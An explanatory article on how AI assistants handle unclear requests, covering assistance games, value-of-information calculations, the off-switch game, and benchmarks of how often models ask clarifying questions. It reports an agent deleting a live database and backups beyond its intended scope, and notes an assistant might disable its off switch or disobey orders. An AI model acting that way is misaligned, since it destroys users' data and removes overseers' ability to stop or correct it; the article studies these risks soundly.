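# Clarifying questions and uncertainty about user intent in AI assistants

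## What does it mean to be unsure what a user wants?

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that responds to requests in ordinary language. Many assistants also work as agents, which run commands, edit files and send messages for the user. People seldom say everything that matters in a request, so the assistant has to work out their intent, meaning what they want, including what they leave unsaid. A clarifying question is one the assistant asks the user to learn their intent before it answers or acts.

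Suppose a user tells an agent with access to a shared folder to "delete the old reports". "Old" may mean last year's reports, or it may mean reports that a newer version has superseded. Last year's final audit is old only in the first sense, since nothing ever replaced it. A draft from this March, replaced in April, is old only in the second. An early draft of last year's audit is old in both. The agent has at least six ways to respond:

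- It can guess. It deletes last year's reports and announces that the job is done.
- It can state an assumption, deleting the same files but adding that it took "old" to mean last year's.
- It can cover several readings, for instance by deleting only the files that are old in both senses and listing the others.
- It can ask which reports the user means and touch nothing until the answer comes.
- It can act reversibly and await correction: it moves last year's reports to an archive folder, tells the user, and puts them back if that was wrong.
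- It can wait for permission, drawing up a list of files and deleting them only once the user approves it.

Stating an assumption and covering several readings are forms of hedging. The last two responses are forms of deference, because they leave the final decision with the user. How well each response works depends on the task. Stating an assumption works well at the top of an essay, where a user who meant something else can say so, but it works badly after a permanent deletion, which the user can't undo.

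Requests of this kind are common in technical work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 69 families of software-maintenance tasks, such as deleting stale branches of code and clearing out old test reports. The vaguer versions of each task replace the exact name with a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several candidates. No system refused outright in more than 2.5 per cent of runs. A wrong guess can do a lot of damage. The paper cites a 2026 incident at PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task meant for a test environment. The instruction did not enforce that limit, and the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups.

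### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

An ambiguous request has two or more reasonable readings that call for different responses. An underspecified request leaves out details that a good result depends on. The word "old" makes the request about the reports ambiguous. The request is also underspecified because the user has not said whether to keep a copy or whether reports that colleagues still use are exempt.

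*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to 48 computer tasks. Each task has six defective versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full request is to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal is a request for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with a missing goal names the file but doesn't specify what to produce. Missing constraints are perhaps the easiest to overlook. In a scheduling task, the full request forbids access to certain material and the defective version omits the ban, so an agent can finish the job and still do something the user would have prohibited.

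Researchers distinguish ambiguous requests from underspecified ones in different ways. In *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks, each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a complete answer, while an underspecified request cannot succeed until someone supplies the missing information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) goes further and holds that an underspecified request lacks information about the case, while the user's intent is not in doubt. That fits a medical question that omits the patient's age, but not a request from a user who wants a copy kept and has not said so, because the missing detail is part of what the user wants. The same paper argues that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are present in the request, whereas nothing in the request shows that a detail has been omitted. The claim about omissions seems right, but the claim about ambiguity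 is too strong, since "delete the old reports" looks clear until one opens the folder and finds two kinds of reports it could mean.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined what people leave out of their questions. The study collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes reports. It compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that the researchers reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of the pairs, the last version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45 per cent lacked a limit of scope such as a period or place, 37 per cent lacked the precise technical term, and 33 per cent lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. Three people using one tool are a small sample, and choosing only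 reworded questions guarantees a high share of omissions, so the figures are better evidence of what people omit than of how often they do so. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) suggests that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. If so, the users who are most confident that they have been clear may never think to add the missing detail.

### Uncertainty about intent and uncertainty about facts

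An agent may also be unsure about the files themselves, such as when a report was written or whether a later version replaced it. The agent can settle these questions by reading dates and version histories. But it could learn every fact about every file in the folder and still not know which ones the user means, because that depends on what the user has in mind. Facts about the files sometimes help. For example, if the folder holds nothing from last year, the agent can rule out one of the two readings.

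The usual mathematics of uncertainty in machine learning captures part of this difference. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard decomposition. Let x be the request, y the correct response (here, the set of files to delete) and θ the internal settings of the model, which the training data never pin down completely. Then

H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x)

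where H is entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possibilities, and E is an average over the plausible values of θ. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, which statisticians call aleatoric, is the uncertainty that remains inside each plausible version of the model. The second, called epistemic, measures how far those versions disagree with one another.

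Suppose that every plausible version gives each reading of "old" a probability of one half. The total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric, and more training data would not reduce it. Now suppose the user has clearly asked for superseded reports, but it is unclear whether anyone replaced the March draft. Half the versions assign a probability of one that someone did, and half assign zero. The total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. Lin and colleagues point out that ambiguity in the request is a reason to ask the user, whereas ignorance of a fact is a reason to look it up or hand the matter to someone who knows. An agent cannot choose between these actions using only a confidence score of 50 per cent, because the score is the same in both cases.

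The fit is imperfect, though, because textbooks describe aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, while one word from the user would remove the doubt about "old". Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position* that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not suit agents that talk to people, and they treat "underspecification uncertainties" as a separate subject.

There is experimental evidence that a model can be good at a task and still fail to work out what the user wants. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on online shopping. When the tasks were fully specified, all of them scored between 81 and 88 per cent. In another test, a language model played a user with a hidden intent and opened with a vague wish, such as needing something to keep a child busy. The tested models could converse with this simulated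 user for as long as they chose, up to a limit, before ranking 15 candidate products. On average, they ranked the intended product first 22 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. The two scores measure different things, so the gap between them is not precise, and the models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Still, poor shopping skill can hardly explain such a large drop.

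### How developers make an assistant

An assistant's habits, including whether it asks or guesses, come largely from its training, which happens in stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes these stages in detail.

Developers first pretrain a model on a vast quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model does little except continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web.

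The next stage is supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues. The model still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of requests with good replies, and only its predictions of the replies are scored. The model learns the form of an assistant's answer, along with whatever else the examples have in common. If every example request gets an immediate answer, the model can't learn from these examples when asking a question would be better.

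Preference training then adjusts the model towards replies that raters judged better. A rater sees one prompt with two or more replies to it, and ranks or scores them. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) gives the usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

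P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward model's number and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. Equal rewards give one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Developers fit r so that these probabilities match the raters' choices. After that the language model writes fresh replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point, since the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective".

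Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but takes fewer steps. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that DPO needs no separate reward model. Developers use the pairs of preferred and rejected replies to adjust the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The model writes no new replies during this training.

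The rater may not be a person. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 preference pairs that the developers of OLMo 3, an openly documented model, made by having a large model write each preferred reply and a much smaller one write the rejected reply. In such data, "better" means "more like the larger model", regardless of what any user wants. Even human raters usually judge replies to a stranger's request. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) contend in *AssistanceZero* that this setting discourages clarifying questions, but whether it does depends on what raters reward.

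The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or code that must pass a test. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that preference training relies on a learned judge, while this stage relies on a program. The program can judge a task only if someone has already specified the goal. For example, it could check whether an agent deleted last year's reports, but only after a person had decided that those were the ones to delete.

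Training recipes vary in practice. Lambert reports that OpenAI's early InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 example dialogues, while the open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million, followed by about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. As of 2026, many developers train separate specialist models and merge their skills at the end.

### Russell's criticism

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine optimises it as if it were certainly right. Reinforcement learning follows this model, since the machine pursues a score that its designers supply. The approach works for chess, but in the wider world people can hardly ever state their objectives completely and correctly. A machine that pursues a faulty objective becomes more dangerous as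 it becomes more capable, since it may act in advance to stop anyone from interfering. Russell proposes that machines should pursue people's actual objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. A machine would then treat what people choose, request, command and permit as evidence about their preferences, and would not take a request as a complete statement of the goal. Because more evidence can arrive, the machine has reason to seek it, to accept correction, and to leave alone the things whose value to people it does not know. If no more evidence could arrive, it might as well average over the possible objectives and act on the result. A formal model called the assistance game makes the idea precise.

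This is why safety researchers are interested in clarifying questions. An agent that assumes one meaning of "old" and deletes the files makes a small version of the mistake Russell fears, while an agent that stops to ask does roughly what he recommends. Researchers can therefore use everyday requests to test his proposal long before any machine is powerful enough to resist correction. They need to find out whether current assistants behave as the proposal prescribes and, if not, why.

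## What does assistance-game theory say an assistant should do?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of helping someone whose goal is hidden. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) applies an early form of this model, which Fern and colleagues first published in 2007, to a computer user clicking through folders to open or save a file. The assistant sees every click but not the destination. At each turn it can offer a shortcut to a folder the user may be heading for, or do nothing, and it does well if the user arrives with less effort.

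The usual definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and an assistant act in a shared world, and the game has these parts:

- a set of states s, such as the contents of a folder together with the conversation so far
- a set of actions aH for the human and another set aR for the assistant
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aH, aR), which give the chance of each next state
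- a set of possible reward parameters θ, which describe what the human wants
- a reward function R(s, aH, aR; θ), the same for both players
- a starting distribution P₀(s, θ), which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and value of θ, and only the human learns θ. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

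For an assistant that takes requests in words, θ is the user's intent. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) expresses this intent in ordinary language and counts messages as actions, so requests, questions and corrections are all moves in the game. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a coding task, θ could be the set of tests the finished program should pass.

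An assistant that shares the human's reward has an objective that is fixed from the start, which is to get the human what the human wants. Learning more about θ helps it pursue that objective better. For example, an assistant that watches someone in the morning may learn that the person wants coffee. It should then help that person get coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach the assistant. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The assistant watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. If only the human's own items counted, the best choice would be two staples, worth 1.02, but the assistant would then infer a strong liking for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human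 instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Fern and colleagues' model cannot represent this teaching, because it treats the human as part of the environment, with habits that do not respond to what the assistant might learn.

### Helping as a single-agent problem

An assistant can't choose the human's strategy, so researchers usually assume one. They write it as a policy πH(aH | s, θ), the probability that a human with intent θ takes action aH in state s. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues (2020) showed that finding the assistant's best strategy against a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, a single agent makes a series of decisions without seeing the whole state of the world. Here the unseen part is θ, and the human's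 actions are evidence about it.

The assistant's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible θ. After each human action it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × πH(aH | s, θ)

A user asks an assistant to "delete the old reports", which could mean last year's reports (reading A) or the superseded ones (reading B). At first the assistant considers the two readings equally likely. Of the users who mean A, 70 per cent would say "old". Only 30 per cent of those who mean B would, and the rest would say "superseded" or "outdated". After hearing "old", the assistant should therefore assign probabilities of 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies, for the user and the assistant, in which the assistant needs only the current state and this belief.

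An assistant could instead learn the reward first and act on it afterwards. Shah and colleagues favor assistance because a single strategy covers both learning and acting, so the assistant can consider how its actions affect what it learns and how what it learns will affect its actions. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites them for one advantage of this approach, that the assistant can reduce its uncertainty where its decisions depend on it. An assistant that learns in a separate phase chooses its questions without considering the task at hand, so it might ask the user about every kind of report before touching a file, including kinds that aren't in the folder. An assistant that learns as it works could start with the early draft of last year's audit, which is old in both senses, and ask only if it reaches a file that is old in just one.

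The problem remains hard despite the equivalence. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy in their model is PSPACE-complete, even when the world itself contains no randomness. No efficient general method is known for PSPACE-complete problems, so practical systems approximate the best strategy.

### When a question is worth its cost

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. For a clarifying question, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* writes it as

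V(q) = E[ max E(U(y) | h, q, o) ] − max E(U(y) | h)

where h is the conversation so far, q is the question, o is the user's answer, y is the result that the assistant produces, and U(y) is the value of that result to the user. Each maximum is over the possible results, and the outer average is over the possible answers. The first term is what the assistant can expect if it hears the answer and then does its best. The second is what it can expect if it does its best now. V(q) is never negative, since the assistant is free to ignore the answer, but asking also has a cost. The user has to read the question, think and reply. The assistant should ask when V(q) is greater than that cost.

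Suppose deleting the right reports is worth 10 and deleting the wrong ones is worth −20, because the deletion is permanent. Under the belief above, guessing A yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, guessing B yields −11, and doing nothing yields 0. If the assistant asks and the user answers truthfully, it deletes the right files and gets 10 − c, where c is the penalty for asking. Asking is therefore better than guessing A, the best alternative, when c is less than 9.

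Now suppose the assistant moves files to an archive folder instead. A wrong guess briefly annoys the user, who has to send a short message, but the outcome is still worth 8. Guessing A yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so the question is worth only 0.6.

| Response | Permanent deletion | Reversible move |
|---|---|---|
| Guess A | 1 | 9.4 |
| Guess B | −11 | 8.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 10 − c | 10 − c |

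The belief is the same in both columns, but the expected loss from guessing is 9 for permanent deletion and 0.6 for the reversible move. Each figure is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause (0.3 × 30 and 0.3 × 2). If asking a question carries a loss of 1, the assistant should ask before deleting but go ahead with the move. An assistant that followed the theory would therefore consider both its confidence and the loss from a mistake when deciding whether to ask. With permanent deletion, asking is worthwhile until the probability of A passes 29/30, or about 97 per cent. With the reversible move, asking is never worthwhile when there are two readings, because the likelier one always has a probability of at least a half, so the expected loss from guessing is at most 1.

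Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build this second case into their version of the game. They observe that research on clarification generally assumed the conversation ends once the assistant acts. If the user can reply "no, the other ones", the assistant can also learn the intent by acting, so it should compare the value of asking with the value of acting and then hearing a correction. They also let the user set the penalties, which seems sensible because some people mind questions much more than others.

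These results depend on the numbers assumed. If the harm from a wrong deletion is 5 instead of 20, the value of the question falls by half, to 4.5. Users don't state these figures, so the assistant has to estimate them with the same incomplete knowledge that made it unsure of the request.

Valuing questions one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the folder holds reports from two departments and two years, the user wants one of the four sets deleted, and all four are equally likely. A blind guess yields 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 20 = −12.5, so the assistant does nothing and gets 0. If it learns the year, a guess between the two remaining sets still yields −5, so it would still do nothing. Asking only about the year is therefore worth nothing, as is asking only about the department, but asking about both is worth 10. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* makes the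 general point that a question may be useful because of the later questions it makes worthwhile. The method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues values each question as though the assistant would act straight after the answer. In this example, it would ask nothing unless it could ask for the year and the department in one message.

### Information gain

Researchers often choose questions by a different measure, expected information gain. This is how much the answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the assistant's belief, whether or not the answer would change the best action.

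In the deletion example, a belief of 0.7 and 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and asking "last year's, or the ones with newer versions?" removes all of it. Suppose the assistant is also unsure whether the user wants to free up space or make the folder easier to search, and considers the two aims equally likely. Asking about the aim would yield a full bit, so an assistant that maximises information gain would ask about it first. But the answer would not affect which files to delete, so its value is zero, while the value of learning which reports the user means is 9.

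Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise information gain on these grounds, and add that it ignores how much different questions burden the user. It also ignores the stakes. The question about which reports to remove yields 0.88 bits whether the files are permanently deleted or archived, although its value is 9 in the first case and only 0.6 in the second. A rule such as "ask until 95 per cent certain" ignores the stakes too, and would have the assistant pester users about mistakes they could undo with one click.

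The purpose of a request determines which facts matter. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The food probably matters more for most pictures, but the table matters more if the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue. Here the purpose is worth asking about, because the answer changes what the assistant should draw.

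Information gain is still a reasonable substitute when all errors are about equally bad and every detail affects the result, as in a guessing game. It is also easier to compute, since it requires only a belief about the user's intent and no estimate of how much the user values each outcome.

### An older source

The idea of weighing the burden of a question against uncertainty about the user's goal is older than assistance games. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) lists twelve principles for software that shares control with its user. They include considering uncertainty about the user's goals, and using dialogue to resolve the key uncertainties while allowing for the chance that a question may bother the user needlessly. Others recommend making poor guesses easy to reject, and doing less but doing it correctly when the goal is unclear.

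Horvitz built these ideas into LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar. For each message the user opened, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or drafted an appointment without asking. The expected value of each option changes linearly with p, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value at the estimated p.

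Suppose, for illustration, that acting is worth 10 if the user wants the service and −10 if not, asking is worth 8 if they want it and −1 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0 either way. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected value is 20p − 10 for acting and 9p − 1 for asking. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.11, ask when p is between 0.11 and 0.82, and act when p is higher. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If that doubles the harm to −20, the threshold for acting rises to 0.90.

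LookOut could also hedge by doing only part of a task. When it could not identify the day of a proposed meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user.

Horvitz's analysis covers one decision about one possible goal at a time. Assistance games extend it to many possible intents and to long sequences of actions, and they make the user a player who can choose what to reveal.

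### Why an uncertain assistant would let someone stop it

Deference to the human follows from the same calculation. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an assistant that has a plan but isn't sure whether the human would like it. The assistant can carry out the plan immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. An agent that drafts a list of files to delete and deletes them only after the user approves is taking the third option.

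Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off yields 0. If the assistant waits, an informed human approves the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once. The assistant needs no special respect for the off switch, because it is trying to do what is good for the human and being stopped is evidence that the plan was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the plan might be good and might be bad. They compare this to the theorem that the expected value of information is never negative, since the assistant learns from the human's decision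 whether the plan was worth carrying out.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting then yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e, which exceeds the 2 from going ahead only if e is below 0.4. If the human decides by tossing a coin, waiting yields 1, and the assistant would do better to go ahead.

The 0.4 is also the probability that the assistant is wrong if it acts. If the possible gains and losses are equal, the assistant should defer whenever the human is less likely than it is to make a mistake. An assistant that is 95 per cent sure of its plan defers only to a human who makes fewer than one mistake in twenty. If it is completely certain, any chance of human error is enough to make it act alone. Designers should worry about an assistant that is very sure of itself and wrong, because it will calculate that it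 should not defer when the human most needs to step in.

A fixed error rate is a crude picture of people, who tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who approves a plan of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, the human approves a plan worth 10 about 88 per cent of the time and a plan worth 1 only 55 per cent of the time. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

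Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

where π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with the value of the plan, and C is the event that the human overrides what the assistant would have done alone. The second term is what the assistant would lose if such interventions came at random, like a power cut. The first is what it gains because they don't. It grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decision follows the value of the plan. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery school. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions follow nothing in particular, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

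Making an assistant very unsure can make it more deferential, but also less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation by setting the assistant's uncertainty higher than the evidence warranted. The assistant had more incentive to wait for the human's decision, but it could no longer tell which plans were worth proposing. The loss in usefulness was greater when it had more plans to choose from. The researchers also point out a gap in the model, which assumes that the human's decision is the assistant's only source of information. If the assistant could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable its off switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

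### When obedience costs value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a game in which the human orders an action at every step and the assistant chooses whether to carry it out. The paper compares an assistant that always obeys with one that uses each order to update its belief about θ, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. If the second assistant has a correct model of the human, it does at least as well on average as the first. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational, since a perfectly rational human always orders the best action.

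For example, an assistant might estimate from long experience a probability of only 0.05 that the user wants the client contracts deleted. The user then orders it to delete a folder that contains them. If this user gives the wrong order one time in ten, the order raises the probability to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32. If deleting the folder gains 10 when the user wants the contracts deleted and loses 10 otherwise, obeying yields −3.6 on average, and leaving the folder alone yields 0. An assistant that always obeys therefore carries out all the user's mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues show that when the human is less rational, sometimes disobeying has a greater advantage in the long run, but the advantage takes longer to appear because erratic orders are also poor evidence of what the human wants.

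Their model doesn't let the assistant ask questions. In the example, asking "the contracts as well?" would be worth 3.2 before subtracting the burden of asking, because the assistant could then delete the folder when the user means it. Much of the apparent conflict between obedience and good results therefore comes from leaving out this option. The assistant must still choose between them when the user is unreachable or there is no time to ask.

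The advantage also depends on a good model of what people care about. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, Milli and colleagues gave the assistant too few or too many features to explain the orders. An assistant with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than one that always obeyed. An assistant that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, an agent might represent reports by their age and size when the user also cares about confidentiality. If the user ordered it to delete a small, recent report, it would treat the order as a mistake and keep a report that the user had good reason to delete.

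One remedy they propose is a trial period. The assistant obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it could have made sense of each one taken alone. If it often could not, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. They conclude that assistants should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. This seems right for orders to stop or to leave something alone, where obeying rarely does much harm. It is less convincing for an order to delete a folder, where it is usually better to ask.

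### What the theory assumes

These results hold only under certain conditions, and a request to a real assistant may not meet them.

Assistance games usually assume that the human knows the goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops this assumption and studies an assistant that helps people who are still learning which options they like. These people sometimes choose an option just to try it, so an assistant that treats every choice as a settled preference will draw the wrong conclusions. In simulations, an assistant that ignored the human's learning could leave the human worse off than having no assistant. Users who request a report or a design are often still working out what they want too. Someone who has never considered whether "old" in their request means last year's or superseded may pick an answer at random when an assistant asks.

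The user's answers also have to be informative. If the user answers wrongly one time in ten, an assistant that follows the answer deletes the right files 90 per cent of the time and gets an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. This lowers the value of the question from 9 to 6.

How much an assistant learns from a person's action depends partly on how it interprets that action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. One shape requires the next block at the side, while the other, an L, can take it at the side or on top. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act only to complete the task expects someone building an L to do this half the time, so it treats the move as weak evidence against the L. If it was already more than two-thirds sure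 that the person wanted the L, it will go on to build the L, and no move by the person can prevent this. A robot that expects people to choose their actions partly to inform it would treat the block at the side as a signal and build the right shape. The outcomes differ only because the robots model people differently, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues regard an accurate human model as essential.

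An optimal pair of strategies also presupposes that the players have coordinated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their solution is the best the two players could do if they agreed on their strategies before the human learned θ. A user and an assistant meeting for the first time have only the coordination that a shared language provides.

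Finally, the assistant's starting belief must give the user's actual intent a probability above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the likelihood of the new evidence, so an intent that starts at zero stays there whatever the user does. Suppose that by "old" the user means reports in the company's former layout, but the assistant has considered only the two readings above, last year's reports and superseded ones. When it asks which of the two the user means, the user, in a hurry, picks the closer one, and the assistant becomes certain of an intent the user never had.

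## How often do assistants ask when a request is unclear?

How often assistants ask varies widely with the model, the task and the instructions. *LHAW* reports that on coding tasks from which researchers had deleted details, GPT-5.2 asked the user a question in 81 per cent of runs, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent of runs on those tasks, but in 79 per cent of runs on a set of office tasks.

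To measure how often assistants ask, researchers need requests they know are unclear. They usually start with a task that has a complete description and a way to check the result, then remove details from the description. The original description records the user's intent. A user simulator, a language model that has read the original, answers the assistant's questions.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as asking. Huang and colleagues count any explicit request to the user for information, approval or permission that the task needs, even if the user doesn't answer. They do not count doubts that appear only in the model's private reasoning, or offers of unrelated help. Wen and colleagues sort responses by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. A study that records only whether the agent asked does not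 distinguish between the last two, although a user can easily correct a stated assumption.

### Finding out which task the user means

Besides online shopping, the experiment by Dai and colleagues covered professional work, such as drafting a letter of intent for a property purchase, and command-line tasks, such as installing a program and using it to train an image classifier. For each task, a language model wrote three opening requests, ranging from vague to fairly concrete. One vague request asked for something to keep a child busy, while a more concrete one mentioned a small child who loves construction vehicles.

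The conversation could last up to 15 turns, and the simulated user's wishes became more definite as it went on. After each turn, the researchers had the model rank the 15 candidates in a separate thread so the list could not influence the conversation. In shopping, the 14 wrong candidates were similar products from an Amazon search. In the other settings, they were versions of the real task with different details, such as another price or output file. A model succeeded if it ranked the right task first when it decided to stop talking and start work.

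With the vaguest requests, the 14 models succeeded on average 32 per cent of the time on the command line, 28 per cent in professional work and 22 per cent in shopping. Results varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on the command line with 61 per cent but reached only 14 per cent in shopping, where Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, reached 54 per cent.

Dai and colleagues also report that people succeeded 48 per cent of the time, but that figure isn't comparable with those averages because it covers only shopping, with the most concrete requests, five products and 50 people who each held one conversation. On the same products, the best model, GLM-5.1, succeeded 37 per cent of the time and the median model about 25 per cent. With so few conversations, people's lead over GLM-5.1 could be due to chance, though their lead over the median model probably isn't.

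People also did worse than every model on the study's combined score, averaging 0.64 while the models averaged between 0.70 and 1.10. The score is 1.5 times the normalised rank of the right task (1 for first place, 0 for last), minus 0.02 for each turn. Fifteen turns subtract only 0.3, so long conversations cannot explain the whole gap to the best models. People put the right product first more often, but when they missed, they seem to have placed it much further down the list.

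A follow-up test gives better evidence about the questions themselves. Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of people's conversations and had them rank the candidates again. The median success rate rose from about 25 to 49.5 per cent, and eight models beat the people who had asked the questions. The models could evidently use the answers well once someone had asked for the right information.

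#### Starting too soon

The three GPT-5.4 models started work after an average of 1.2 to 2.4 turns, the Gemini and Claude models after 3.7 to 5.9, and the small Qwen3.5-9B after 6.4 to 8.5. The models ranked in almost the same order in all three settings. For some models, the researchers could also measure the entropy of the model's belief over the 15 candidates, from 0 (certain) to 1 (all equally likely). Conversation lowered this entropy by at most about 0.03 for the GPT-5.4 models, so they acted on roughly the belief they started with. For the Qwen models, it fell by up to 0.29.

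Longer conversations alone did not help much. In shopping, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded only 16 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 models may have started quickly partly because the set-up lacked step-by-step reasoning. In a separate shopping test, where real users each had a past purchase in mind, GPT-5.4 talked for about 12 turns.

#### Skill at the task and skill at finding it

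Although the 14 models were about equally good at fully specified shopping tasks, the average normalised rank they gave the intended product varied from 0.28 to 0.81. In the other two settings, where the models differed more in skill, skill accounted for 43 and 50 per cent of the differences in this rank between models. A further 39 per cent came from something unrelated to skill. Models that were good at identifying the task in one setting tended to be good at it in the others, even after the researchers allowed for skill. Skill therefore explains some but not all of the differences, at least among these 14 models, which include several from the same families.

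#### What training changed

Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping task, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning with the combined score as the reward. They called a model confident if its belief had below-median entropy when it started work.

| Qwen3.5-9B in shopping, vaguest requests | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
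| Right product first | 15% | 20% | 24% |
| Turns before starting | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Wrong and confident | 53% | 31% | 19% |
| Wrong and uncertain | 32% | 50% | 58% |

The model became much less likely to be confidently wrong, but only a little more likely to be right. The combined score rose from 0.24 to about 0.6, but the scores imply that the right product moved on average from about eleventh place to about eighth, where a random ordering would put it. On the five products from the human study, the trained versions succeeded 22.5 and 27.5 per cent of the time. These results come from one small model in one setting, so larger models might gain more or less.

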